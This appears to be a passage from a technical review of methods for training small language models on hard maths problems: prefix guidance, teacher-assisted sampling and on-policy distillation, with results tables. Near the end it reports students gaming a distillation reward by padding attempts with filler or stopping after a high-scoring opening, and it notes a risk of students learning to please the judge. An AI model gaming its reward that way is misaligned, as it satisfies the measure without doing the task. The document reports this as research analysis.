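Without easy problems, guidance raised pass@1 on the hard set by only two points, but it had a larger effect on how many problems the student could solve given 16 attempts at each. The student solved about 109 of the 256 problems, compared with 84 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

The large gain in pass@1, from 2.24% to 13.98%, came when the mixture included 1,000 easy problems. With a prefix, the model could earn rewards on the hard problems from the start, which would weaken ray interference. Adding the guided copies also raised the hard problems' share of the training set from a fifth to a third. But the share of unguided copies fell to a sixth, so extra unaided practice can't explain the gain.

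Guidance helped more on HMMT, the harder competition. With 1,000 easy problems in the training set, adding guidance made no measurable difference on AIME but raised pass@16 on HMMT by ten points, or about three problems out of 30. On AIME, adding easy problems helped more than adding guidance. Combining the two gave the best results on both competitions.

All of these figures come from one student, which was already good at mathematics and had a pass@16 of 7% on the hard problems before training. The results therefore show that guidance helps with problems a student solves very rarely, but not whether it helps with problems the student can't solve at all.

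A later experiment by a team that includes one of POPE's developers partly confirms the result. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) trained the same student on part of POPE's hard set, using solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. POPE beat GRPO and the other baselines, but a method that rewards partial progress did better. In that method, a Gemini model judges how many of the expert's intermediate results an attempt has reached, so an attempt with a wrong final answer can still earn some reward.

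Fu and colleagues say that POPE tells the student not to restate the prefix. If they used that instruction, their comparison used the version of POPE that had transferred less well. They also limited training attempts to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, so many attempts probably failed because they ran out of tokens. Partial credit is especially useful then, because it rewards an attempt that was on course when it was cut off.

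### The same solutions as SFT targets

SFT on the full expert solutions hurt the student badly, leaving it at 2.00% on the hard problems and lowering its AIME score by 14 points. One of the human solutions that Qu and colleagues print suggests why. The problem asks for the smallest set of numbers with a certain property. Its writer claims that k + 4 numbers are enough, says that suitable values exist without giving any, and dismisses smaller sets in one sentence. The final answer may be right, but a student that imitates this text learns to assert answers without deriving them.

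The other baseline used the same prefixes as POPE, each followed by a correct ending that the student had written. Much of the text was therefore in the student's own style, and the damage was smaller. Qu and colleagues describe the AIME result as close to the starting model's. This is true of pass@16, but pass@1 fell by ten points. When they continued with reinforcement learning, the student's entropy stayed low, and the student solved fewer hard problems than with POPE.

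These baselines involve very little training. With one solution per problem, the published settings of three passes in batches of 128 give only six updates. It is also unclear whether the scores in the table include reinforcement learning, because Qu and colleagues describe the baselines in one place as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and in another treat reinforcement learning as an addition to them. Limozin and colleagues' successful SFT used about 46,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The POPE experiment shows that a few hundred terse solutions work better as prompts than as training targets, but it provides little evidence about SFT at that larger scale.

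### Prefixes from the student's own solutions

PrefixRL, a closely related method from the same month, can work without an outside expert. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took prefixes from the student's own solutions. They selected 1,000 competition problems that the student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had failed 512 times, then kept sampling until it had solved each one once. The set therefore contained only problems that the student could solve, though rarely.

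The argument for PrefixRL is that it reuses computation from earlier training. Developers often train on problems that earlier runs have attempted millions of times, and those runs leave behind a few correct solutions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a solution that took 1,000 attempts to find contributes to one batch and is then discarded. PrefixRL cuts that solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of the way through, and uses the three resulting partial solutions as starting points for the rest of training.

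Searching in advance also takes less compute than searching during training. Setlur and colleagues use the standard estimate that generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and updating on that token takes another six. By that estimate, a thousand attempts made only to find a solution take as much compute as 250 attempts that are also used for an update.

Training mixes the 3,000 prefixed problems with the 1,000 originals. The prefix appears at the start of the student's answer, as though the student had written it, whereas POPE puts it in the question. As in POPE, the student doesn't train on the prefix tokens. The cut points are late because a short opening often reveals nothing useful. On five problems that Setlur and colleagues examined, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped.

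They also prove that adding prefixed problems doesn't change the goal of training. The proof assumes that a single model could write all the stored solutions. That model would solve every problem with or without a prefix, so a student can earn the highest possible total reward only if it also solves every original problem. A student that falls short of that maximum could still raise its total by improving only on prefixed problems, so experiments are needed to find out whether the skill carries over.

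### Changes in how the student begins

To measure the transfer, Setlur and colleagues trained the Llama student only on prefixed problems. Accuracy rose first for prefixes of about the length used in training, then for shorter ones, and finally for problems with no prefix. They call this back-generalization. It was slower when all the training prefixes were very long, taking up to 800 training steps to appear. With long prefixes written by a Qwen model, it was still weak after 800 steps.

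Simple stitching can't fully explain the effect, because a student that had learned only to finish solutions would still begin them as before. Setlur and colleagues tracked the student's strategies on two problems by counting keywords. On one, about 90% of the student's prefixed attempts initially mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which also appeared in more than half of the prefixes. During training, the student gradually replaced it with Dirichlet's theorem, which fewer than 2% of attempts had mentioned at first. Its unprefixed attempts changed in the same way, although it had never trained on them.

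So training on the later part of a solution also changed how the student began its solutions, presumably because the same parameters produce both parts. The student could even abandon the strategy in its prefix. POPE's explanation allows for some of this, since it relies on similar situations producing similar activations.

Another experiment suggests that the prefix has to be relevant to help. The student trained on a problem about scheduling games in a sports league, with a solved problem about friendships among 300 people in its context. Both concern how many links each member of a network can have. Pass@4 reached 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which the student had never been asked to solve. Training on the league problem alone raised pass@4 on that problem to only 18%, and pairing unrelated problems gave no such benefit.

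The student didn't become much more likely to reproduce the friendship solution word for word, so it hadn't memorized the text. It might still have learned the answer, 151, by mentioning it while working on the league problem.

### PrefixRL against SFT and LUFFY

With equal computation, including the search for solutions, PrefixRL reached a given accuracy on the training problems about twice as fast as the best alternative, SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Its final accuracy without prefixes was about 45 points higher for the Llama student and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Llama's pass@1 also rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025.

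PrefixRL beat LUFFY, which adds a complete solution to each group, by more than ten points on AIME, HMMT and a set of olympiad problems. Setlur and colleagues kept LUFFY's usual group composition and tried three values of its reweighting constant. But they had only 1,000 solutions, all to very hard problems, while LUFFY's developers had about 45,000 of mixed difficulty. The comparison therefore shows which method makes better use of a small set of solutions to hard problems.

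The SFT baseline had the same handicap. SFT on 1,000 solutions reduced the student's entropy sharply, and pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that more solutions would lessen the problem but require more resources up front.

Before any of these experiments, Setlur and colleagues had already put the Llama student through large-scale SFT, with five passes over OpenThoughts3, a public collection of long reasoning examples. PrefixRL improved the model further. This is some of the best evidence that prefixes can still help after large-scale SFT, on the problems that SFT leaves unsolved.

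The prefixes can also come from another model. Llama learned as much from Qwen's solutions as from its own, and Qwen's took less computation to find because Qwen solved the problems more often. Llama's solutions helped Qwen less. A developer with access to a stronger model would therefore do better to use its prefixes.

### Smaller and weaker students

Qu and colleagues concede that guidance may not be enough when a student lacks the knowledge a problem requires, and that such a student may need to train on the expert's text. Their explanation also depends on the student understanding the prefix and following the instruction. Both conditions are harder for a small model to meet.

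*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) compared the main prefix methods on three Qwen2.5-Instruct students. The students trained on MATH problems that the starting model had failed 64 times, with prefixes taken from the dataset's solutions. The table shows average pass@1 on three other sets of mathematics problems and, in brackets, unguided pass@1 on the training problems.

| Method | 7B | 3B | 1.5B |
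|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8 (1.0) | 23.5 (1.0) | 17.6 (1.8) |
| POPE | 30.3 (6.8) | 24.0 (6.1) | 17.9 (2.9) |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 (4.0) | 23.4 (4.5) | 16.4 (2.0) |
| BREAD | 29.5 (5.7) | 22.7 (4.7) | 17.5 (2.4) |
| Off-Context GRPO | 31.7 (6.2) | 25.2 (1.3) | 19.4 (2.5) |

POPE's lead over GRPO on new problems shrank from 2.5 points with the largest student to 0.3 with the smallest. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small students do worse with the earlier prefix methods than with plain GRPO. Their results support this for PrefixRL and BREAD, but not for POPE, which stayed slightly ahead of GRPO at every size. The 3B and 1.5B figures come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

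The scores in brackets measure the transfer more directly. The 3-billion-parameter student kept most of the benefit, solving the training problems in 6.1% of unaided attempts, compared with 1.0% after GRPO. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the difference was about one percentage point. The results here do not test PrefixRL in its original form, because the prefixes came from short reference solutions rather than long attempts by the student or a similar model.

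Agrawal and colleagues' Off-Context GRPO gives less credit to successes that depended on the prefix. It weights the update by each token's probability without the prefix divided by its probability with the prefix. If the student succeeds with probability p unaided and q with the prefix, a full correction would multiply the credit for a success by p/q on average. With p at 0.1% and q at 50%, that leaves 0.2% of the credit.

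A full correction would remove nearly everything the prefix had added, because on average it gives the same update as training without guidance, which is tiny when p is tiny. Off-Context GRPO keeps more of the signal because it corrects each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios over the whole attempt. Its results with the 3-billion-parameter student fit this analysis. The student hardly improved on the hard training problems, at 1.3%, yet had the best average on the other tests. That lead must have come from something other than mastering the hard problems, or from chance.

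*PIVOT* (2026) reports the clearest failure of prefixes used only as prompts, on Survo, a puzzle in which the solver fills a grid with numbers to match given row and column totals. With POPE-style guidance from a teacher's correct solutions, the student averaged 0.14% accuracy over eight attempts per puzzle and solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles at least once. When it trained on the teacher's prefixes directly, it averaged 59.05% and solved 94.20% at least once. This looks like the case that Qu and colleagues set aside, in which a student has to learn the opening steps themselves. The result also agrees with *UFT*, where small students did better when they also trained on the hints.

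## Letting a stronger model help the student write its attempts

A prefix is fixed before the student starts writing, so it can't depend on the student's mistakes. Two methods from 2026 use the teacher more flexibly. ZPPO shows the student a summary of the teacher's solution beside one of the student's wrong attempts. In PICO, a teacher rules out some of the student's possible next tokens while the student is writing. Both methods are meant to help the student without training it on text too unlike its own.

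In their developers' experiments, both methods beat GRPO and LUFFY, which adds complete expert solutions to the student's attempts. The developers say a correct solution is more useful for training when the student was likely to write it, but it is less clear that this is why the methods work.

### A correct and a wrong solution in the prompt

In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3.5 students with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, using a 27-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. The training questions all came with images, such as charts and geometry diagrams. The student attempted each question eight times and the teacher four times. A question counted as hard if the student's success rate was below one half, so the hard questions included some that the student already solved occasionally.

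For a hard question, the program can build two new prompts. The first adds to the question a correct solution by the teacher and a wrong one by the student, in random order. The teacher has shortened both to at most five lines. The prompt states that one is correct and one is wrong, but not which. The second prompt lists the student's wrong answers, labeled as wrong, with shortened versions of the reasoning behind them. It needs no correct solution, so the program can build it even when the teacher fails too.

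The student makes eight new attempts from each of these prompts. GRPO trains on them together with the attempts at the original question, using the usual rewards of 1 and 0. The teacher's text serves as context, and the student trains only on tokens it wrote itself.

Hard questions also go into a pool for repeated practice. Each training step uses 384 new questions, up to 96 from the pool, and at most 96 of the special prompts, with the hardest questions first. A question leaves the pool once the student solves it without help in at least half of its attempts. The oldest questions also drop out when the pool exceeds 10,000, which is how most questions left when the student was small.

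The 2-billion-parameter student learned to solve many of these questions without help. Of the questions that it failed on all eight attempts and that came up again, 28% later reached a 50% success rate, compared with 4% for GRPO with the same pool but no special prompts. The student may have memorized some of the answers, because its prompts had included them. The benchmark results are better evidence, since they come from new questions with no added solutions.

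### ZPPO's results by student size

The table gives average scores on 16 benchmarks of questions about images. The distillation column shows results for on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores every token of the student's attempts. All three training methods used the pool of repeated questions.

| Student | Before training | Distillation | GRPO | ZPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.0 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 50.3 |
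| 2B | 56.8 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 62.0 |
| 4B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| 9B | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 73.0 |

ZPPO's lead over GRPO shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.6 as the students get larger. The questions that larger students still find hard are more often ones the teacher can't solve either, so fewer prompts include a correct solution.

The 2-billion-parameter student also improved on ten benchmarks of almost entirely text questions, although it had trained only on questions with images. Its average was 45.3 before training, 47.4 after GRPO and 50.4 after ZPPO, while distillation lowered it to 43.8. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 29.5% after ZPPO and 19.3% after GRPO. The gain on AIME 2025 and 2026 was much smaller, with 20 correct answers out of 60 compared with 18.

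The smallest student's text average rose from 25.2 to 33.1, but it still solved only one of the 60 AIME problems. Its largest gain was on GPQA, from 12.1% to 42.4%. The starting score was far below chance, so part of this gain must come from giving usable answers more often.

The teacher also judged answers that a simple comparison couldn't confirm, during both training and testing, so a student might have learned to write answers that this teacher accepts. Lee and colleagues rescored the test answers with seven other judges, and ZPPO still scored higher than GRPO and distillation.

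### Why the prompt doesn't reveal which solution is correct

Lee and colleagues tried several versions of the first prompt with the 2-billion-parameter student. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to judge how many of the student's attempts were copied from a solution in the prompt.

| Added to the question | Copied attempts | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 47.4 | 59.2 |
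| correct and wrong solutions, anonymous | 14% | 49.1 | 60.8 |
| the same, with final answers removed | 16% | 48.5 | 60.0 |
| the same, not anonymous | 79% | 46.5 | 57.9 |
| only the correct solution | 87% | 46.3 | 57.6 |

Showing the student only the correct solution was worse than giving no help. The student answered 88% of these prompts correctly from the start, but mostly by copying, which it can't do when the solution is absent. The student wrote every token itself, so sampling on-policy from a prompt that contains help isn't enough.

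With the anonymous pair, accuracy began at 23% and rose to 56%. A student that picked one of the two answers at random would be right half the time, so some of the later successes may have been lucky guesses. But a prompt with only the two final answers did not improve on GRPO, so the student seems to benefit from the reasoning in the solutions.

Much of ZPPO's benefit depends on continuing to help with a question after the student first succeeds at it. Lee and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.1. With eight attempts per question, a question then counts as hard only if every attempt fails, so a single success removes it from the pool. At this threshold the text average was 47.9, only half a point above GRPO.

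The wrong solutions also help. Using only the second prompt, which contains no correct solution, raised the text average to 48.5. In the same setting, five earlier methods that use expert solutions or prefixes, including LUFFY and BREAD, scored lower than GRPO, between 45.8 and 46.2.

### Ruling out tokens as the student writes

PICO (Policy-Compatible Reinforcement Learning) helps only when all eight of the student's attempts fail. In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics. The teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is no larger than either student, but it is given an expert solution that the student is not.

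After a complete failure, the student writes one more attempt with the teacher's help. For each new token, the program takes these steps:

1. It lists the student's 50 most likely next tokens and ranks the teacher's.
2. It keeps the tokens on the student's list that are also among the teacher's top k, starting with k = 1.
3. It raises k until the kept tokens have at least 80% of the student's probability. If 20 teacher tokens aren't enough, the student chooses without help.
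4. It samples from the kept tokens in proportion to the student's own probabilities.

Suppose the student has written "Since n is even, we can" and the expert solution goes on to factor an expression. The probabilities might be:

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's rank | Probability after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| write | 0.60 | 2 | 0.73 |
| factor | 0.22 | 1 | 0.27 |
| assume | 0.15 | 3 | 0 |
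| all others | 0.03 | lower | 0 |

With k = 1, only "factor" remains, and its probability of 22% is too low. With k = 2, "write" and "factor" together have 82%, so the program stops and divides each probability by 0.82. The teacher has excluded "assume", but the student still gives "write" a higher probability than "factor".

The 80% limit means that the teacher can never rule out a token that the student gives more than 20% probability. PICO therefore can't directly correct a mistake the student is very likely to make, but it can remove many small risks. If a solution has 30 critical tokens and the student has a 15% chance of going wrong at each, the student succeeds in 0.8% of attempts, but it would always succeed if the teacher ruled out all 30 mistakes.

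If the helped attempt is correct, it replaces one of the eight failures, and GRPO trains on the group. A correction for the teacher's influence multiplies each token's weight by the share of probability kept, so the weight starts between 0.8 and 1. LUFFY gives unlikely expert tokens much lower weights, even though its reweighting raises them.

### How often PICO rescued a problem

The single helped attempt was correct on about 80% of the all-fail problems for the 4-billion-parameter student and 76% for the 8-billion one. Adding it raised the smaller student's share of informative groups from 57.2% to 91.9%. Some of these attempts may have reached the right number without sound reasoning.

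The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks and two sets of expert-level questions from many subjects, all answered without help.

| Student | Before training | GRPO | LUFFY | PICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.8 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.9 | 31.8 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

PICO beats LUFFY by about two points at both model sizes, but it wasn't compared with SFT on expert solutions followed by reinforcement learning, which beat LUFFY by over ten points in Limozin and colleagues' corrected experiments. The smaller student also remained much weaker than its teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The student scored 23.1% on AIME 2025, while the teacher scored 48% in Qu and colleagues' tests, which allowed longer answers. A developer who wanted a good 4-billion-parameter model could have used the teacher instead.

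In another experiment, the teacher and student were copies of the same model, and the teacher's only advantage was access to the expert solution. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the attempt written with the teacher's help succeeded on 36% of the tasks that the student had failed every time. After training, the student working alone completed 79.1% of tasks in unfamiliar settings, compared with 71.6% for GRPO and 74.6% for LUFFY. So PICO can work without a stronger model if an expert solution is available.

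### Whether likely solutions teach more

None of Wang and colleagues' experiments isolates the effect of how likely the student was to write a solution. That would require training the same student on correct solutions to the same problems and varying only this likelihood. The closest experiment replaced the helped attempts with ones the teacher wrote alone, and the average on the four mathematics benchmarks fell from 37.2 to 33.8, close to GRPO's 32.7. The drop can't be attributed to likelihood alone. The attempts used still had to be correct, but the teacher may have solved a different set of problems, and the correction may have given the teacher's tokens lower weights.

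Supervised fine-tuning provides more direct evidence. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) collected answers to MATH questions from two teachers. For each question, they selected the answer the student was most likely to write and the one it was least likely to write, then trained a separate copy of the student on each set. The table shows the best accuracy on MATH-500 during one and five passes through the data.

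| Student | One pass, likely / unlikely | Five passes, likely / unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6 / 41.8 | 57.6 / 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.4 / 52.2 | 66.8 / 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 / 66.0 | 78.8 / 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 78.8 / 71.8 | 79.0 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2 / 91.6 | 92.0 / 93.0 |

The smallest students did much better with likely answers, and more training didn't close the gap. The 8-billion-parameter student eventually did better with unlikely answers, reaching a best average over ten benchmarks of 70.7, against 66.6 with likely ones. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the better set depended on the checkpoint. Two Llama students showed a similar pattern, though the advantage of unlikely answers at 8 billion parameters was under one point.

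The selection rule was based on likelihood, not correctness, so the unlikely answers may have contained more mistakes. It also compared the probabilities of whole answers, which tends to favor short ones. Li and colleagues had found that small students learn better from short solutions. The experiment therefore supports using familiar text for small students, but doesn't show that familiarity itself causes the benefit.

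When every solution is correct, the likelihood a student assigns to a whole solution can be a misleading guide to how much it will learn from it. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) compared long solutions from several teachers and found that students could learn less from the teacher whose solutions they assigned a higher likelihood. Scoring each step separately, given only the text just before it, ranked the teachers correctly. The paper suggests that students learn individual steps and recombine them, so an unfamiliar solution can still be useful if its steps are familiar.

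PICO also keeps individual tokens close to the student's distribution, but not whole attempts. The rule removed about 6% to 9% of the student's probability per token on average. At 6%, a student writing alone would have a 0.94^1000 chance, or about 10⁻²⁷, of staying within the same limits for 1,000 tokens. Many of the excluded tokens were probably harmless differences in wording, but a complete attempt written with help is still far from typical of the student.

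Two other studies also fine-tuned students on teachers' solutions. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that the most useful solutions contain tokens with low probabilities but high ranks among the student's choices. A token with a probability of 5% can still be the student's second choice if the rest is spread over many alternatives. The student can learn from such a token, yet it is still close to what the student would write itself. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) selects correct solutions by how easily the student could reproduce the first steps after its own mistake. This method had the highest average accuracy with both students tested, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters, but it also tailored the solutions to each student's typical failures, which could account for some of the gain.

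### The cost of running a teacher

ZPPO needs only the teacher's text, so in principle the teacher could be a commercial model whose token probabilities aren't available. Training the 2-billion-parameter student took 79 hours on 64 H100 GPUs, compared with 69 hours for GRPO. The true difference is probably larger, because GRPO's run also reserved a quarter of the GPUs for the teacher and judge. Extra computation alone doesn't explain ZPPO's advantage, since doubling GRPO's attempts per question took 123 hours and raised its text average only from 47.4 to 47.6.

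PICO needs an expert solution for each problem and the teacher's probabilities at every token. The teacher and student must also use the same tokenizer, which usually means choosing both from the same model family. On four H20 GPUs, the average training step took 43.6 minutes, compared with 28.3 for GRPO. GRPO could have taken about 50% more steps in the same time, though its training reward had already leveled off while PICO's was still rising.

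## A teacher that scores every token of the student's attempts

ZPPO and PICO change how the student's attempts are generated, but both still judge an attempt only by its final answer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt by itself and the teacher scores every token instead of checking the answer, so the student can learn even from a wrong attempt. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues described the method for language models in 2023, and by 2026 it was part of the training of large open models such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.

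Scoring every token works well for students that already write reasonable solutions. A student that rarely succeeds gives the teacher mostly flawed text to score. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that the teacher's scores are less reliable on such text, and that training on them can make the student worse.

### How the scores work

Both models read the problem and the student's text so far. The score of the next token is then

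log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

This score replaces the advantage in the policy gradient, except that each token has its own. If the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the student does, the token gets a positive score, and training makes it more likely. If the two models assign the same probabilities, every score is zero.

Suppose the problem is 10 − 2 × 3, which equals 4. The student wrongly does the subtraction first and begins "8 × 3".

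| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| × | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.18 |

The teacher would hardly ever begin with 8, so that token gets a large penalty, while the other two get almost none. Reinforcement learning with an answer check would give all three tokens the same negative advantage, or zero advantage if every attempt in the group failed. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu (2025) compares reinforcement learning to playing chess and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to having every move graded from blunder to brilliant.

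The amount of feedback also grows with the length of the attempt, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, while a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information. For a student that succeeds 1% of the time, the mark carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always the same. An 800-token attempt gets 800 scores from the teacher. The scores aren't independent, and each is only the teacher's opinion, but together they can show where the attempt went wrong.

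The usual version scores only the tokens the student writes, so the student still has to write a good token now and then, which is much easier than writing a whole correct solution. If the student begins with the right token 1% of the time and the teacher would 90% of the time, about one attempt in 100 gets a score of +4.5 for that token, even if the rest of the attempt is wrong. Other versions compare the two models' probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, which takes more computation.

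Since there is no group average to compute, one attempt per problem is enough. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, for the same total computation, one attempt per problem on many problems gave higher final accuracy than two or eight attempts per problem on fewer problems. Like PICO, the method needs the teacher's token probabilities and normally a shared tokenizer.

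### A tenth of the cost of reinforcement learning

Lu's post highlighted a comparison in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). An 8-billion-parameter student began at 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many. That figure presumably excludes training the teacher, which matters to a developer who doesn't already have one.

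Before either run, the student had trained on a teacher's solutions. It could solve more than half the problems in a difficult competition, and much of what it wrote would have resembled the teacher's own writing. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a student that nearly always fails.

It also doesn't show whether the student learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions), allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On-policy distillation gave a clear advantage with up to about 64 attempts. With more, the original model caught up with the distilled one, as Yue and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. In this experiment at least, the teacher's scores mostly made the student's rare successes more common.

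### How a mistake affects the teacher

The arithmetic example also shows the method's main weakness. Once the student has written "8", the teacher is scoring continuations of text that it would almost never have generated itself. Its scores for "×" and "3" reflect how naturally they continue that text, and "× 3" is a natural way to continue a wrong calculation. A good teacher may instead give a higher probability to a word such as "wait", which would give "×" a negative score, but the further the student goes in the wrong direction, the less the teacher's scores can correct it.

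In *ADWIN*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that, across 2,048 student attempts, a teacher became less certain about the next token as the attempts went on. The share of attempts in which every token so far was among the teacher's top choices also fell quickly, but this share cannot rise as an attempt gets longer, so the growing uncertainty is the more useful finding. Neither measurement shows that the later scores were wrong.

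More direct evidence comes from *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, in which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut off attempts by Qwen3-1.7B at four points and had a 4-billion-parameter teacher continue from each. Starting from the student's text lowered the teacher's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 57.8% to 53.7%, which was still far above the 22.5% the student scored alone.

The timing of help matters more than this modest gap suggests. In *Pass the Baton*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the same kind of teacher take over briefly at points where it would have changed direction and the student didn't. On 128 problems, these interruptions raised the student's accuracy from 27.7% to 42.0%. Skipping the earliest points reduced accuracy to 34.0%, and a longer delay reduced it to 29.5%. When the teacher replaced only one token at each point, with a word such as "But", it wrote just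 0.35% of the text and accuracy still reached 35.0%. A few early decisions therefore account for a good part of the student's failures.

### Why the strongest teacher taught worst

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student if its scores don't suit the student's text. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers: the ordinary 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and a version of each given further reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model with the extra training was the best at mathematics, but its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training and did worst of the four. The best student came from the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with the extra training.

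To explain this, they define a teacher's informativeness as

average score per token in correct attempts − average score per token in wrong attempts

If a teacher gives tokens an average score of +0.05 in the student's correct attempts and −0.10 in its wrong ones, the teacher's informativeness is the difference, 0.15, and training favors the correct attempts. If the difference is zero, the scores don't separate correct attempts from wrong ones, and if it is negative, they favor the wrong ones.

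The strongest teacher's informativeness stayed negative throughout training. The two ordinary teachers' informativeness was close to zero, and their students improved quickly at first and then leveled off. The teacher whose student did best began below zero and rose above it during training, which is when its student pulled ahead. A single measurement before training would therefore have counted against this teacher. With only four teachers tested, informativeness plausibly explains these results and is a useful warning sign during training, but it is not yet a reliable way to choose a teacher in advance.

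Wang and colleagues also found that the average score can rise without better reasoning. Suppose the scores in a wrong attempt of 500 tokens add up to −100, an average of −0.2. If the student adds 1,500 filler tokens that score zero, the average becomes −0.05, and the penalty on each bad token shrinks too. In some runs, attempts grew until they reached the length limit. In another, the student learned to write a short opening that the teacher scored highly and then stop before doing any mathematics. Accuracy collapsed in both cases while the average score went up. Limiting the size of individual scores prevented this. The runs with the four teachers already had such a limit, so changes in length don't explain why the strongest teacher failed.

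### Training only on problems the student finds hard

If scores are least reliable on wrong attempts, training on hard problems alone should be the worst case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correcting or Continuing?*, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the main teacher. They selected 904 problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time and trained on them in several ways. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, mostly on AIME 2024. Meanwhile, the student's token probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's.

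They think the student learned to continue its mistakes the way the teacher would. That would produce both the closer match and the lower accuracy, but they didn't check whether the trained student corrected itself less often.

Their calculation that eight declines out of eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time overstates the evidence. Only six of the eight configurations tested on-policy distillation, since one used reinforcement learning without a teacher and another imitated reference solutions. The configurations also weren't independent, because most shared a 30-problem test and an untrained student as the baseline. That student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three runs, and comparing everything with a lucky 46.7% would make most methods look harmful. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points. The method probably didn't help on these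 problems, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

The same software did improve a weaker student, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on easier problems. Its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.2% on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. So the software was not at fault, although the student, the teacher and the difficulty of the problems all changed at once.

Students that fail most hard problems can still improve when trained on problems of mixed difficulty. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on DAPO's competition problems. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 1.8% to 13.4% with on-policy distillation, compared with 8.2% with GRPO and 4.9% with SFT on the teacher's solutions. This is a reason to keep easier problems in the training set when the student is weak.

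### Reusing the student's first attempts

Training on fresh attempts can cause problems. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which the student writes one attempt per problem before training starts, then trains on those stored attempts throughout. The teacher scores them only once. Each score also depends on the student's own probabilities, which change as it learns, so the program recalculates those at every step.

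Training on stored attempts gave higher accuracy, averaged over the course of training, than training on fresh ones for 14 of 17 pairs of student and teacher, though in four of those the gain was less than a point. It was also up to 11 times faster. The table gives average scores on four competitions. Overlap is the share of each model's 64 most likely next tokens that are also in the other's top 64, averaged over attempts the student made before training.

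| Student and teacher | Overlap | Untrained | Fresh attempts | Stored attempts | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B, its mathematics expert | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

Part of the difference in the first two rows comes from the length allowed for each attempt. Fresh attempts could run to 16,384 tokens, while stored ones stopped at 4,096. When both had the shorter limit, results with stored attempts were about 9.5 and 4.2 points higher.

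The advantage was largest for pairs with low overlap (a correlation of −0.73 across the 17 pairs). Zhao and colleagues think that when the two models differ a lot, each round of training pushes the student's new attempts further from anything the teacher would write, which makes the next round of scores worse. Stored attempts can't drift like this. In line with this explanation, when they switched a well-trained student from stored to fresh attempts, it fell back to the level reached with fresh attempts alone, but only if the overlap was low.

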